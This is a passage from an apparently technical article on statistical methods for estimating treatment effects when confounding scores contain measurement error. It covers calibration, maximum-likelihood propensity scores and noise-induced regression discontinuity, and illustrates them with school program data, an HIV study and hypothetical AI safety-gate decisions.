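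The method needs strong surrogacy, a correct model of how the release decision depended on true safety, and an estimate of the error variance. The analyst can't take β from an ordinary logistic regression on W, because the error in W would usually make the estimate too small. Wen and Yan show that, for the balancing methods they study, repeated measurements remove the need to assume a particular shape for the error distribution. A developer could get these measurements by rerunning its tests on stored checkpoints.

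### Predicting the true score from treatment status

Nguyen and Stuart designed a method for researchers who want to keep using ordinary matching or weighting. It replaces the unknown true score X with a prediction, E(X | W, Z, A), based on the observed scores W, the other recorded variables Z and the treatment A. The treatment helps predict the true score if the committee responded to true safety, because a model it sent for remedial training was then probably less safe than an untrained model with the same observed score.

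In the example, the prediction is w/2 for an untrained model and w/2 − 0.5 for a trained one. Matching on this prediction therefore produces the same pairs as before, which are a point apart. A prediction from W alone would be the same for both models, and matching on it would leave the half-point gap.

The method works because the prediction's errors average zero at each predicted value in both groups, so groups with the same distribution of predictions have the same average true score. This is weaker than full balance, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the effect if outcomes depend linearly on the true score within each treatment group and that relationship doesn't vary with the other recorded variables. Incident rates may well not meet these conditions, since a fall in safety could matter more for a model that is already unsafe. But in Nguyen and Stuart's simulations, the method also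 balanced the spread and shape of the true scores when its statistical model was correct. It increased the variance of the estimates, but reduced the bias by enough to make them more accurate overall.

Unlike the corrected weights, the method can also handle weak surrogacy, provided the analyst's model includes an effect of the committee's score on the treatment. If the gate used only W, this model should show that the treatment adds no information about X beyond W, and using its predictions should amount to matching on W. Leaving out that effect would repeat the mistake of the errors-in-variables regression.

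The model can't separate true score from error without several measurements. Even the simplest version needs at least two whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the other variables, and allowing for an effect on treatment requires more. Nguyen and Stuart also exclude scores taken after the treatment. Fresh reruns of the original checkpoints are useful because their errors can't have influenced the committee. But the simulated data sets had 1,000 units each, and a developer with forty candidates would have much less data for estimating the model.

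### Several scores with related errors

Release committees usually see more than one safety score, and the errors in these scores may be correlated. If the same judge grades a test of harmful requests and a test of dangerous advice, a model whose style the judge dislikes will score too low on both.

Correlated errors are harmless if the committee used only the recorded scores, in which case the analyst should match on all of them. They matter when the scores stand in for true safety. Suppose released and withheld models differ by 1 in average true safety, with a variance of 1 within each group, and the analyst matches on the average of four scores, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average has a reliability of 0.8 and matching leaves a gap of 0.2. If their correlation is 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.62 and the remaining gap is 0.38. However many such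 scores the analyst averaged, at least a third of the gap would remain.

Hong and colleagues simulated a related problem with two confounders, each with its own noisy measure. Bias shrank as the confounders' true values became more closely correlated, because each measure then carried some information about the other confounder, but it grew as the errors in the two measures became more closely correlated. Including accurately measured variables that are correlated with a poorly measured confounder also reduced bias, even if those variables affect only the treatment. For AI models, the amount of computing power used in training might be such a variable, if it is related to safety.

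They then looked at real data on smoking and body mass index, with energy and protein intake as confounders. Biological markers provided the true intakes, and the errors in self-reported energy and protein intake correlated with each other at between 0.59 and 0.82. Among men, adjusting for the markers gave a difference in body mass index of 0.57 between those who had ever smoked and those who hadn't. Adjusting for the self-reports gave 1.03 or 1.08, depending on the questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the example shows how much the choice of measure can change an estimate but provides little evidence about the effect of smoking.

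### Choosing what to balance

The records of scores and decisions rarely show which kind of gate the developer used, but rerunning the test on the original checkpoints can help. If the gate used only W and unrelated factors, trained and untrained candidates with the same W should get the same average score on the rerun. If the trained candidates do worse, the committee probably knew something about their safety that the recorded score didn't capture. The difference also estimates the gap in true scores that matching on W would leave.

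This check is weak with forty candidates. For the committee that gave equal weight to the score and a private report, the remaining gap was 0.62, while the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.53 with one rerun of each checkpoint and 0.32 with ten. The check also would not detect evidence about dangers that the test doesn't measure, such as a flaw a tester noticed in one alarming conversation. Balancing X would not remove confounding from such evidence either.

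| What the gate responded to | Does the error in W affect later incidents? | What the analyst must balance |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded score and unrelated factors | No | W, which also balances X; balancing X alone would work too |
| The recorded score and unrelated factors | Yes | W |
| True safety, through unrecorded evidence or a score the analyst doesn't have | No | X, using a method that assumes strong surrogacy |
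| The recorded score and true safety | No | X, using a method that lets W affect the treatment |
| The recorded score and true safety | Yes | Both W and X |
| Dangers that the test doesn't measure | Yes or no | Those dangers as well; W and X are not enough |

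## Estimating propensity scores that balance true scores

Suppose a release committee uses only the recorded safety score W and unrelated factors, and the error in W has no effect on later incidents. Matching on W is then enough in principle, but balancing the true score X also works and can be much more precise. Wasserman and colleagues developed two ways to estimate a propensity score that balances true scores in this case.

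They had in mind Texas's Additional Days School Year program, which helps pay for up to 30 extra days of teaching for pupils from pre-kindergarten to fifth grade. According to IES's *The Impact of Texas's Additional Days School Year Initiative* (2022), a grant record from the US education department's research arm, an estimated 94 local education agencies joined in the first year. These agencies choose which of their schools take part, and their choices are probably influenced by a federal law that identifies schools where a group of pupils, such as Black pupils or English learners, consistently does badly.

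Some of these groups contain only a few pupils. The error variance of a group's average is the error variance for one pupil divided by the number of pupils. In the study's simulation, the error for one pupil has a standard deviation of 250 points, so the error for an average has a standard deviation of 25 points with 100 pupils and 102 points with six. AI safety scores are averages over prompts, so the score of a candidate tested on 50 prompts has ten times the sampling variance of the score of one tested on 500.

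### The assumption, and why true scores might still be better

Wasserman and colleagues assume that no unrecorded variable affected both participation and the outcomes, though luck on the test may affect which schools join. Under this assumption an analyst could match on the observed averages, but the error in them predicts treatment without predicting the outcome, so balancing it rules out good matches with no benefit. Wasserman, Elliott and Hansen's slides for a talk on the method, *Propensity scores for coarsened data due to small-cell suppression of subgroup covariates*, give the example of three schools with the same true score but different observed scores. The treated school had a very unlucky test day, so neither untreated school has a similar observed score, although both are equally good matches in true score.

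The slides also give a practical reason to use predicted true scores. States hide the averages of small groups to protect pupils' privacy, and some publish an average only if the group has at least forty pupils. A propensity score based on observed averages can't be calculated for a school whose average is hidden, but a predicted true score can replace the missing average.

### Regression calibration

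Regression calibration replaces each observed score with a prediction of the true score, then estimates the propensity score by logistic regression as usual. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* describes it as probably the most common correction for measurement error.

Wasserman and colleagues predict the true scores with a hierarchical model, which splits each group's observed average into four parts:

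observed average = value expected from the school's characteristics + school's deviation + group's deviation + error.

The analyst can't separate the group's own deviation and the error using the scores alone, because each group has only one average. But testing agencies publish the standard deviation of the error for a single pupil. The analyst squares that figure and divides it by the number of pupils in the group to get the variance of the error in the group's average.

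The model then moves each observed average toward the value it would expect from the school's characteristics and its other groups. It moves a noisy average further than a precise one. For AI candidates whose true scores have mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction is

W / (1 + error variance).

Suppose two candidates both score −1, with error variances of 0.25 and 4. Their predicted true scores are −0.8 and −0.2. Matching on the observed score treats them as equivalent, whereas calibration would match the noisily measured candidate with a precisely measured one that scored −0.25.

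If a group's average is missing, the prediction uses only the school's characteristics and other groups. An analyst could do the same for a candidate that skipped one of several safety tests. The prediction will be too favorable if the developer skipped the tests it expected the candidate to fail. Predictions for schools will also be biased if the small groups whose averages are hidden do systematically better or worse than the model predicts.

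The usual theory behind calibration requires strong surrogacy, which the committee's own score violates. Calibration can still work if the committee used only W and unrelated factors, because the prediction is then right on average for both trained and untrained candidates. If the committee also had private evidence, matching on the prediction would leave a gap in true scores between the two groups, as Nguyen and Stuart warn.

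Meyer and Christian (2025), in *Controlling For Measurement Error in Evaluation Models*, tested calibration on a program for pupils whose noisy scores put them in the bottom quarter. In a simulation of 10,000 pupils where the program's true effect was 0.25, standard errors-in-variables regression estimated 1.150 and calibration estimated 0.273. On real results for 50,520 eighth graders in one state, the regression estimated 0.378 and calibration estimated 0.028.

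In the simulation, ordinary regression on the noisy score gave 0.273, the same as calibration. With one score and the same error variance for every candidate, calibration only rescales the score, so it doesn't change the regression's estimate of the effect or the matches. Calibration helps when some candidates' scores contain more error than others'.

### The maximum-likelihood propensity score

The other method keeps the committee's response to the observed score and averages it over the luck a candidate might have had. Let A be 1 for a candidate that got remedial training, and suppose the committee's decisions follow a logistic regression:

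P(A = 1 | W) = Λ(β₀ + βW), where Λ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here β₀ and β describe the response to the observed score, so the analyst can estimate them by ordinary logistic regression on W. The method is named after maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit that regression.

Now take a candidate with true score x. Its observed score is x plus an error with mean 0 and variance τ², so

β₀ + βW = (β₀ + βx) + β × error.

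Write η for β₀ + βx. If the error is normal, β × error is normal too, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = |β|τ. Averaging the chance of training over every possible error gives the propensity score for the true score:

e(x) = ∫ Λ(η + u) × (1/s) × φ(u/s) du,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of u. Other recorded variables simply add terms to η. With several scores, s² is the variance of the weighted sum of their errors, or βᵀΣβ in matrix notation, where Σ contains the error variances and covariances.

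This integral has no simple exact formula. Wasserman and colleagues use an approximation that John Monahan and Leonard Stefanski published in 1992, which replaces the logistic curve with a weighted average of three normal curves:

Λ(u) ≈ 0.2522 Φ(0.9079u) + 0.5852 Φ(0.5778u) + 0.1626 Φ(0.3640u).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable N falls below z. The analyst can average each of the three terms over the error exactly. Φ(k(η + u)) is the probability that N is below k(η + u), which is the same as the probability that N − ku is below kη. Since N − ku is normal with variance 1 + k²s², the average is Φ(kη / √(1 + k²s²)). The whole propensity score is then

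e(x) ≈ Σ p × Φ(kη / √(1 + k²s²)),

where the sum runs over the three weights p and their scales k. Li (2026), in *Certified minimax normal-scale mixtures for the logistic-normal integral*, calculates that the three-term version is never wrong by more than 0.000044. That is negligible for matching, though it could be a 4% error in a propensity score of 0.001, which would matter to an analyst who weights by its inverse.

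Nobody knows x, so the analyst uses the predicted true score from the hierarchical model.

### A candidate that scored −1

In the running example, true scores and errors both have a variance of 1. Let β₀ be 0 and β be −2, so that low scorers are more likely to get remedial training. A candidate with an observed score of −1 has a Λ(2), or 0.88, chance of being sent for training.

Its predicted true score is −0.5, so η is 1 and s² is 4. The three terms are:

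| Weight p | Scale k | kη / √(1 + k²s²) | Φ of that value | Contribution to e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2522 | 0.9079 | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.169 |
| 0.5852 | 0.5778 | 0.378 | 0.647 | 0.379 |
| 0.1626 | 0.3640 | 0.294 | 0.616 | 0.100 |

The terms add up to 0.648, so the propensity score falls from 0.88 to 0.65. There are two reasons for the fall. First, the predicted true score is −0.5, and an observed score equal to that would give a chance of training of Λ(1), or 0.73. Second, error can move the observed score away from the true score. An error of −1 would raise the chance to 0.95, and an error of +1 would lower it to 0.27. The positive error changes the chance by more than the negative one does, so the average is lower than 0.73.

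The propensity score of a candidate that scored +1 instead rises, from 0.12 to 0.35. This brings the two candidates' propensity scores much closer together, which is how the method improves overlap.

### Calipers

Analysts often match two units only if their propensity scores differ by no more than a set amount, called the caliper, as Austin (2010) explains in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*. They usually measure the difference in logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which for the logistic regression above is β₀ + βW. Analysts drop any treated unit that has no untreated unit within the caliper.

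In the example, a caliper of 1 logit lets the observed-score method match candidates whose observed scores differ by up to 0.5. On the maximum-likelihood scale, the candidates that scored −1 and +1 are 1.2 logits apart instead of 4, so the same caliper allows observed scores to differ by about 1.6. Matched candidates' expected true scores can then differ by 0.8, compared with 0.25 under the observed-score method, so some of the extra matches are simply looser.

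With one score and equal errors, the maximum-likelihood method doesn't change which untreated candidate is closest to a given treated one. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* repeats a common rule that sets the caliper at 0.2 times the standard deviation of the logits. Under that rule, both methods would allow a difference of about 0.28 in observed score and produce almost the same pairs. As with calibration, any real improvement must come from differences in the amount of error.

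### The simulation

Wasserman and colleagues simulated 500 schools, each with four groups of pupils. About a third of the schools took part in the program. In one version, all four groups were large, averaging about 60 pupils. In the other, two groups were moderate, averaging 44 pupils, and two were small, averaging six. The study's settings imply a reliability of about 0.85 for the average of a typical large group, 0.8 for a moderate one and 0.36 for a small one.

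The probability of taking part depended on the observed averages, but the outcomes depended only on the true scores, the program and fresh test-day error. Participating schools had true scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the rest. The program raised scores in those schools by 5.5 points on average, or about 0.07 standard deviations of true scores.

The analysis used full matching, which divides schools into sets containing both treated and untreated schools, with calipers of 0.5, 0.7 or 1 logit. When every group was large, the widest caliper left 10% of treated schools unmatched using observed scores, 8% using calibration and 7% using maximum likelihood. When two groups were small, the figures were 21%, 5% and 2%. The calipers had the same width in logits for every method, so some methods may have left fewer schools unmatched partly because their scales were more compressed.

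Leaving out fewer schools is useful only if it brings the estimates closer to the truth. The table gives the bias and, in brackets, the root-mean-squared error, which measures the typical size of the error from bias and random scatter combined. All figures are in points on the school test.

| Size of group | Observed scores | Regression calibration | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −0.6 (17.6) | −1.3 (17.1) | −1.4 (16.0) |
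| Moderate | −0.7 (26.5) | −4.4 (19.7) | 8.2 (17.0) |
| Small | 0.4 (50.7) | −0.9 (34.2) | −12.9 (35.3) |

For large groups, the choice hardly matters. For small groups, both corrections cut the total error by about a third, though the observed scores had the smallest bias. Matching on observed scores is right on average but scatters widely, partly because it discards a fifth of the treated schools. Calibration reduces the scatter at little or no cost in bias. (Over 1,000 simulations, a bias of −0.9 is within what chance would produce.)

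Maximum likelihood also reduces the scatter, but its bias for small groups is −12.9 points, while the true effect is 5.5. Its average estimate for these groups would be 5.5 − 12.9 = −7.4, so a helpful program would look harmful. For moderate groups in the same schools, the average estimate would be 13.7, more than double the true effect. An analyst who compared only root-mean-squared errors would rate the two corrections about equally for small groups and prefer maximum likelihood for moderate ones.

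Wasserman and colleagues leave the cause of this bias to future research. The AI example suggests one possibility. A candidate with an error variance of 1 and an observed score of −1 has a maximum-likelihood propensity score of 0.648, and so does a candidate measured without error whose true score is −0.305, so the method matches them. But the first candidate has a lower expected true score, −0.5, and a higher actual chance of training, 0.88 instead of 0.65. If equal numbers of both kinds have this propensity score, the average true score is −0.42 for the trained candidates and −0.35 for the untrained ones, which makes the training look slightly worse than it is. Matching on the calibrated score avoids this problem, because candidates with the same prediction have the same expected true score whatever their error variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias for moderate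 groups went the other way.

The study also tried two alternatives to matching. Weighting by the propensity score had a positive bias in every case, from 5.8 to 35.9 points. The other method did better. It fits a flexible curve to the untreated schools and uses it to predict what each treated school's outcome would have been without treatment. With calibration, its total error for small groups was 24.4 points and its bias was −0.3.

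The smallest total error in the study, for any method and group size, is 9.9 points, while the effect is only 5.5. Part of this error arises because the outcome is also a test average, which for a small group is as noisy after the program as before. Matching cannot remove that noise. To detect the effect in small groups four times out of five, an analyst matching on calibrated scores would have to reduce the scatter from 34 points to about 2, which would take roughly 300 times as many schools, or 150,000. In the simulation, both corrections also used the exact error variance, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

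### The Texas schools

Wasserman and colleagues then applied the methods to 125 Texas schools that added days in 2020–21. Texas held no tests in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so the latest earlier scores were from 2019. They matched the schools and checked the matches, but didn't estimate the program's effect because they judged the 2019 scores too old to remove the confounding reliably.

The researchers used math and reading averages for Black and Hispanic pupils in grades three to five, along with school characteristics. Calibration and maximum likelihood used the public data, in which Texas withholds averages for groups of fewer than five pupils. The observed-score method had an advantage because the researchers filled in its missing averages from confidential pupil records.

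All three methods matched all 125 schools, so the corrections no longer had their main advantage from the simulation. The average standardized difference in predicted true scores was 0.033 with maximum likelihood, 0.039 with observed scores and 0.046 with calibration, compared with 0.080 before matching. Matching on public data with maximum likelihood was therefore about as good as matching on the fuller confidential data without a correction, which helps anyone who can get only the public data.

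The averages hide some failures. For Black third graders, calibration increased the difference from 0.09 to 0.16 in math and from 0.02 to 0.19 in reading. The other two methods also increased the reading difference, but by less. Balancing two groups, three grades and two subjects with a single propensity score is hard when only 125 schools got the treatment.

### The placebo test

A placebo test checks for an effect where there can't be one. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) uses the example of flu shots and hospital stays for influenza. People who look after their health are more likely to get the shot and may be less likely to be hospitalized anyway. A flu shot can't prevent broken bones, so if vaccinated people also had fewer fractures after adjustment, the researcher would suspect that the adjustment had failed.

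Wasserman and colleagues used the 2019 scores of White and Asian third graders, which they had left out of the matching. Extra school days in 2020–21 can't have changed a test taken in 2019, so the matched groups should have had similar scores. The table shows how much higher the average score was in schools that later added days, with p-values adjusted for testing four outcomes.

| Pupils and subject | Observed scores | Regression calibration | Maximum likelihood |
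|---|---|---|---|
| White, math | 12.7 (p = 0.40) | 14.2 (p = 0.34) | 12.1 (p = 0.45) |
| White, reading | 2.1 (p = 1.00) | 8.1 (p = 0.61) | 6.2 (p = 0.85) |
| Asian, math | 43.9 (p = 0.0016) | 47.3 (p = 0.0020) | 42.8 (p = 0.0009) |
| Asian, reading | 41.1 (p = 0.0093) | 42.2 (p = 0.0098) | 41.4 (p = 0.0047) |

All three methods failed for Asian pupils. Their scores were already more than 40 points higher in the participating schools, and an evaluator who relied on this matching could have mistaken such a gap for an effect of the extra days.

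Wasserman and colleagues suggest that small groups may be the cause. At the median school, no Asian third graders took the math test, and even at the 75th percentile only three did. But small groups on their own should produce large standard errors, and the estimated gaps are more than three standard errors from zero. The age of the scores can't be the cause either, because the matching variables and the placebo outcomes both date from 2019. Balancing Black and Hispanic pupils' scores evidently didn't balance everything that distinguished the participating schools.

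The results for White pupils are less reassuring than their p-values suggest. With calibration, the 95% interval for the math gap runs from about −3 to 31 points before adjusting for multiple tests, so there could still be substantial bias. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) makes the general point that failing to detect bias may only mean the sample was too small.

For AI models, a suitable placebo would be a safety score measured before the remedial training and not used in the matching. Suppose the committee sent models for training because they gave dangerous medical advice, and the developer had also tested the same checkpoints for leaking private data. If the trained models leaked more than their matches before training, the two groups probably differed in more than medical advice. But with twenty matched pairs, the test would usually miss a difference of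 less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

### What an AI analyst would need

Either correction requires an error variance for each candidate's score. School testing agencies publish the standard deviation of their error, but AI developers would usually have to estimate it from repeated tests. If the analyst sets the error variance too low, the predictions stay too close to the observed scores. If it is too high, the predictions move too far toward the average, and candidates whose true scores differ look alike.

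The analyst also needs the original scores of every candidate considered for release, including those the developer never released. The logistic regression estimates how the committee responded to scores, which can't be done from the released models alone. The hierarchical model moves noisy scores toward the average for similar models, and an outsider with scores only for released models would be using an average that is too high.

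Lastly, both methods need far more models than any one developer is likely to have. In the running example, estimating the slope β = −2 from forty candidates would give a standard error of about 0.6, even with a single score and no other variables. The effect is even harder to estimate. The difference in true score between two candidates with the same observed score has a standard deviation of 1, so n perfectly matched pairs give a standard error of 1/√n. With twenty pairs, that is 0.22, which is larger than an effect of 0.2. Detecting that effect four times out of five would take about 196 pairs, or nearly 400 candidates, even if the analyst could observe each model's later safety without error.

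A developer might reach 400 by counting every saved checkpoint, but checkpoints from the same training run are near-copies, so they provide much less information than 400 separate models. Combining developers would add more distinct models, but each has its own tests and committee, so the logistic regression would have to describe several release processes at once.

Neither correction can create overlap under a strict cut-off on a single score. When all the scores are equally noisy, the predicted true scores of trained and untrained candidates overlap no more than their observed scores do.

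## Estimating effects when a fixed cut-off decides

If a developer sends every candidate with an observed score W below 0 for remedial training and none of the others, no trained candidate has the same score as an untrained one, so matching on W is impossible.

Because the scores contain error, the true scores of released and withheld models still overlap. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate whose true score is 0.5 below the cut-off passes when the error raises its score by at least one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. A candidate whose true score is 1.0 below needs an error of at least two standard deviations and passes 2.3% of the time. A newer method relies entirely on this overlap, which the usual method for fixed cut-offs does not use directly.

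### Comparing candidates near the cut-off

The usual method is regression discontinuity, which compares units just below a cut-off with units just above it. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960, and *Multilevel Regression Discontinuity Models with Latent Variables* (2026) notes that education researchers often use it, typically with test scores that are noisy measures of some underlying ability. The method assumes that average outcomes would change smoothly with the score if nobody got the treatment, and also if everybody did. Any sudden jump at the cut-off must then come from the treatment:

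effect at the cut-off = average outcome just below it − average outcome just above it.

In the running example, suppose the outcome is a candidate's later safety, measured without error on the same scale as the true score, and remedial training adds 1 to it. A candidate that scored w has an expected true score of w/2. Later safety therefore averages w/2 + 1 below the cut-off and w/2 above it, so the jump at 0 equals the full effect of 1.

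Comparing the average outcomes of candidates within half a point on each side gives 0.75, because those below the cut-off already had true scores about 0.25 lower. A narrower window reduces this bias but contains fewer candidates. Analysts therefore usually use local linear regression, which fits a straight line on each side and compares the heights of the two lines at the cut-off. This removes the bias if the relationship is close to straight within the window.

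The method needs a lot of data. In the running example, only 28% of candidates, or about 11 of the 40, score within half a point of the cut-off. To detect an effect of 0.2 four times out of five, an analyst using that window would need about 1,570 candidates inside it and nearly 5,700 in all, compared with nearly 400 for perfectly matched pairs. With a wider window, the analyst would need fewer candidates, but the straight line might fit badly.

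The estimate applies only to candidates whose observed score is at the cut-off. Because of error in the scores, these candidates still vary in their true scores, with a standard deviation of 0.71 among those that scored exactly 0. But we can infer little from the estimate about a candidate that scored −3, and the developer may care most about its worst models.

### Rounded scores, reruns and overrides

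As with matching on W, error in the developer's own score doesn't bias this comparison. Bias can arise when the analyst has a different version of the score from the one the developer used. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (Dong and Kolesár, 2023) surveyed regression discontinuity papers in leading economics journals and found such a discrepancy in 23% of them, most often because of rounding or grouping.

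Dong and Kolesár show that the analyst can ignore the discrepancy between the analyst's score and the developer's if the analyst's score puts every unit on the correct side of the cut-off and average potential outcomes change smoothly with that score. The jump in average outcomes at the cut-off then gives the average effect for units whose analyst score is at the cut-off. If the discrepancy is also unrelated to the size of the effect among units with the same developer score, this is a weighted average of the effects at the scores the developer could have seen for those units.

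For example, suppose a developer retrains every candidate that scores below 95%, but publishes scores rounded to the nearest whole number. A published 95 could be a 94.6, which failed, or a 95.3, which passed. The analyst can drop every candidate with a published 95 and compare the rest, which economists call a doughnut design. Dong and Kolesár tried this with data on 186,575 young people in Florida, whose right to preregister as voters depended on their exact date of birth. They pretended to know only the month of birth and dropped everyone born in the cut-off month. The estimates changed, and the confidence intervals were generally wider.

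Using scores from a rerun of the test causes much more trouble than using rounded scores. In the running example, a second run would put a third of the candidates on the wrong side of the cut-off. Normal errors have no maximum, so no doughnut is wide enough to exclude every misplaced candidate, and the sudden change in treatment at the cut-off becomes gradual. *Evaluating Maternity Leave Reforms When RD Fails* (2026) describes a real case in which error in the observed variable effectively eliminates the jump. The analyst therefore needs the score that the developer acted on.

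Occasional overrides are easier to handle. Suppose 80% of candidates just below the cut-off and 10% of those just above it get remedial training, and later safety is 0.7 higher just below the cut-off. The estimated effect of the training is then 0.7 / (0.8 − 0.1) = 1. This is called a fuzzy design, and the estimate applies to candidates whose treatment depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. Dong and Kolesár require that no candidate near the cut-off would get the training only if it passed, and such a candidate is hard to imagine here. Overrides based on a tester's private concerns would bias a matched comparison, but they don't bias this estimate if such concerns are about equally common just above and just below the cut-off.

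### Using the error to balance true scores

Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced randomization in regression discontinuity designs*, use the error in the scores as a source of random assignment. Among candidates with the same true score, only chance determines which ones fall below the cut-off. An analyst can't observe the true scores, but one who knows the distribution of the error can weight the trained and untrained groups so that their true scores balance.

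The method assumes that a strict cut-off on the recorded score decided the treatment, that the analyst knows the distribution of the error in that score, and that the error is unrelated to the potential outcomes given the true score. The analyst doesn't need to know how the true scores are distributed or how they affect incidents.

An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose the error is −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Of 160 candidates, half have a true score of −1 and would cause 60 incidents per 100,000 conversations without remedial training. The other half have a true score of 0 and would cause 50. Training reduces every candidate's rate by 10, and the developer trains those that score below 0. The analyst cannot see the true scores.

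| Observed score | Trained? | Candidates with true score −1 | Candidates with true score 0 | Average incidents per 100,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Yes | 20 | 0 | 50.0 | −1 |
| −1 | Yes | 40 | 20 | 46.7 | 1 |
| 0 | No | 20 | 40 | 53.3 | 1 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 20 | 50.0 | −1 |

Without weights, the trained candidates average 47.5 incidents and the untrained ones 52.5, so the training seems to prevent only 5. Comparing just the two scores next to the cut-off gives 6.7. With the weights, the averages are

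- trained: (60 × 46.67 − 20 × 50) / 40 = 45
- untrained: (60 × 53.33 − 20 × 50) / 40 = 55

and the difference is the true effect, −10. Subtracting the 20 candidates that scored −2 from the 60 that scored −1 leaves the equivalent of 20 candidates with each true score, and the same happens on the other side of the line.

These weights come from the error probabilities alone. A candidate with a true score of −1 has a 1/4 chance of scoring −2 and a 1/2 chance of scoring −1, so on average it contributes −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4 to the trained group. It also has a 1/4 chance of scoring 0, so it contributes 1/4 to the untrained group as well. A candidate with a true score of 0 likewise contributes 1/4 to each. The weights would therefore work for any mix of these two kinds of candidate. In general, a candidate with true score x contributes

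h(x) = ∫ γ(w) p(w | x) dw,

where γ(w) is the weight for an observed score of w and p(w | x) is the probability density of that score. The groups balance when h(x) is the same for both. Positive weights alone can't achieve this here, because the trained group would always lean toward lower true scores.

Real true scores take many values, and weights that balance all of them almost perfectly can be so extreme that the estimate becomes very noisy. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a compromise:

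1. Estimate the distribution of observed scores.
2. Choose the weights that minimize (1/n) × (average squared weights, summed over the two groups) + (largest gap in h(x))², where n is the number of units. The first part limits random scatter and the second limits bias.
3. Calculate the weighted average outcome in each group and subtract.
4. Estimate the random error in that difference.
5. Work out the largest bias that the remaining imbalance could cause, allowing for every distribution of true scores that fits the observed ones and any outcomes within their known range.
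6. Widen the confidence interval to cover that bias.

If the effect varies with the true score, the result is an average that gives most weight to candidates that could easily have scored on either side of the cut-off. The analyst can estimate a different average by adding a term to step 2, such as the effect on candidates that a stricter cut-off would newly send for training. A developer considering a stricter standard would want to know that effect. Eckles and colleagues tested this on an artificial cut-off built from the test scores of 18,174 children. The confidence intervals contained the true effects even away from the cut-off, but grew wider with distance.

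### HIV patients in South Africa

Eckles and colleagues also reanalyzed *Treatment eligibility and retention in clinical HIV care* (2017), a study of 11,306 patients who entered HIV care in South Africa in 2011 and 2012. Guidelines at the time made patients eligible for immediate drug treatment if they had fewer than 350 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per microliter of blood. The question was whether eligibility kept more patients in care a year later.

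A patient's measured CD4 count varies from one blood sample to the next. Eckles and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of this error at 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, using another study in which 553 people were each measured twice. A patient with a true count of 423 would therefore have a measured count below 350 about 16% of the time.

The table compares their estimates with those of standard methods. The 2020 figures come from the first draft by Eckles and colleagues (2020). An effect of 0.11 means that the share of patients who stayed in care was 11 percentage points higher.

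| Method | Version | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the error | 2020 and 2024 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Local linear regression | 2020 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Local linear regression with a bias correction | 2024 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Regression discontinuity with a curvature limit estimated from the data | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| The same, with the limit that the error guarantees | 2024 | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.20 |

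The intervals overlap widely, so the methods' results are consistent. The standard methods have narrower intervals because they assume that retention changes smoothly with the CD4 count, and they estimate how smoothly from the data. The curve looked about twenty times smoother than the measurement error could guarantee. When Eckles and colleagues assumed only the guaranteed smoothness, the interval included zero. Readers can use the larger, more precise estimates if they trust the apparent smoothness. If they trust only the laboratory's measurement error, the effect is probably positive but could be very small.

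### Applying the method to AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to use a fixed cut-off for their major release decisions, so the method would be better suited to an internal gate with a strict pass mark. Unlike doctors, AI developers can rerun a test on a stored checkpoint as often as they like, which lets them measure the error in its scores directly.

Underestimating the error in the scores is fairly safe. Eckles and colleagues show that the intervals remain valid but become wider, because the method then treats fewer units as having had a real chance of landing on either side of the cut-off. If the error is overestimated, the intervals may not be valid. For the children's test scores, Eckles and colleagues used the lowest error estimate in the data set.

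If a model has a true pass rate of 90% and must pass 38 of 40 prompts to pass a test, the binomial formula gives it a 22% chance of passing the test. But if the model fails the same four prompts every time, it will never pass the test.

The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting only variation between runs as error. A weakness that the prompts happen to expose is then part of the true score, which also makes it easier to assume that the error is unrelated to incidents. However, this leaves less randomness for estimating the effect. If reruns vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a candidate whose true score is 0.5 below the cut-off has practically no chance of passing.

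The error could still affect incidents if the developer monitors low scorers more closely. Ordinary regression discontinuity works as long as the monitoring changes gradually with the score, because candidates just above and just below the cut-off get almost the same amount. Weighting by the error is no longer guaranteed to work, although a straight-line effect of the score would happen to cancel out in the 160-candidate example. Neither method works if the extra monitoring starts at the same cut-off as the training, since both estimates of the training's effect would include the effect of the monitoring.

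The biggest obstacle is having too few candidates. Eckles and colleagues simulated a gate much like a safety test, in which each unit must get 60% of its answers right, the later outcome is yes or no, and the treatment has no effect. With 50 questions and 1,000 units, the error-based method's 95% interval extended 26 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Even with 10,000 units, it extended 8 points. Lengthening the test to 200 questions with 1,000 units widened the interval to 40 points each way, compared with 34 for a standard regression discontinuity method, because a more accurate test leaves less of the decision to chance. A 50-question test also has only 51 possible scores, too few to balance every true score, so some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data.

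Incident rates create another difficulty because the allowance for bias in step 5 depends on the range of possible outcomes. If the analyst assumes only that between 0 and 100% of a model's conversations cause an incident, an allowance of 1% of that range is 1,000 incidents per 100,000 conversations, far larger than rates of around 50. An upper limit of 200 per 100,000 would reduce the allowance to 2, but the analyst would have to justify that limit.

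A developer could also create randomness by drawing lots for candidates near the cut-off. The analyst would then know every candidate's chance of training without modeling the error. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, show that in a model with one straight line for each group, the estimate becomes steadily more precise as the share of randomized units rises.

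### Testing until a pass

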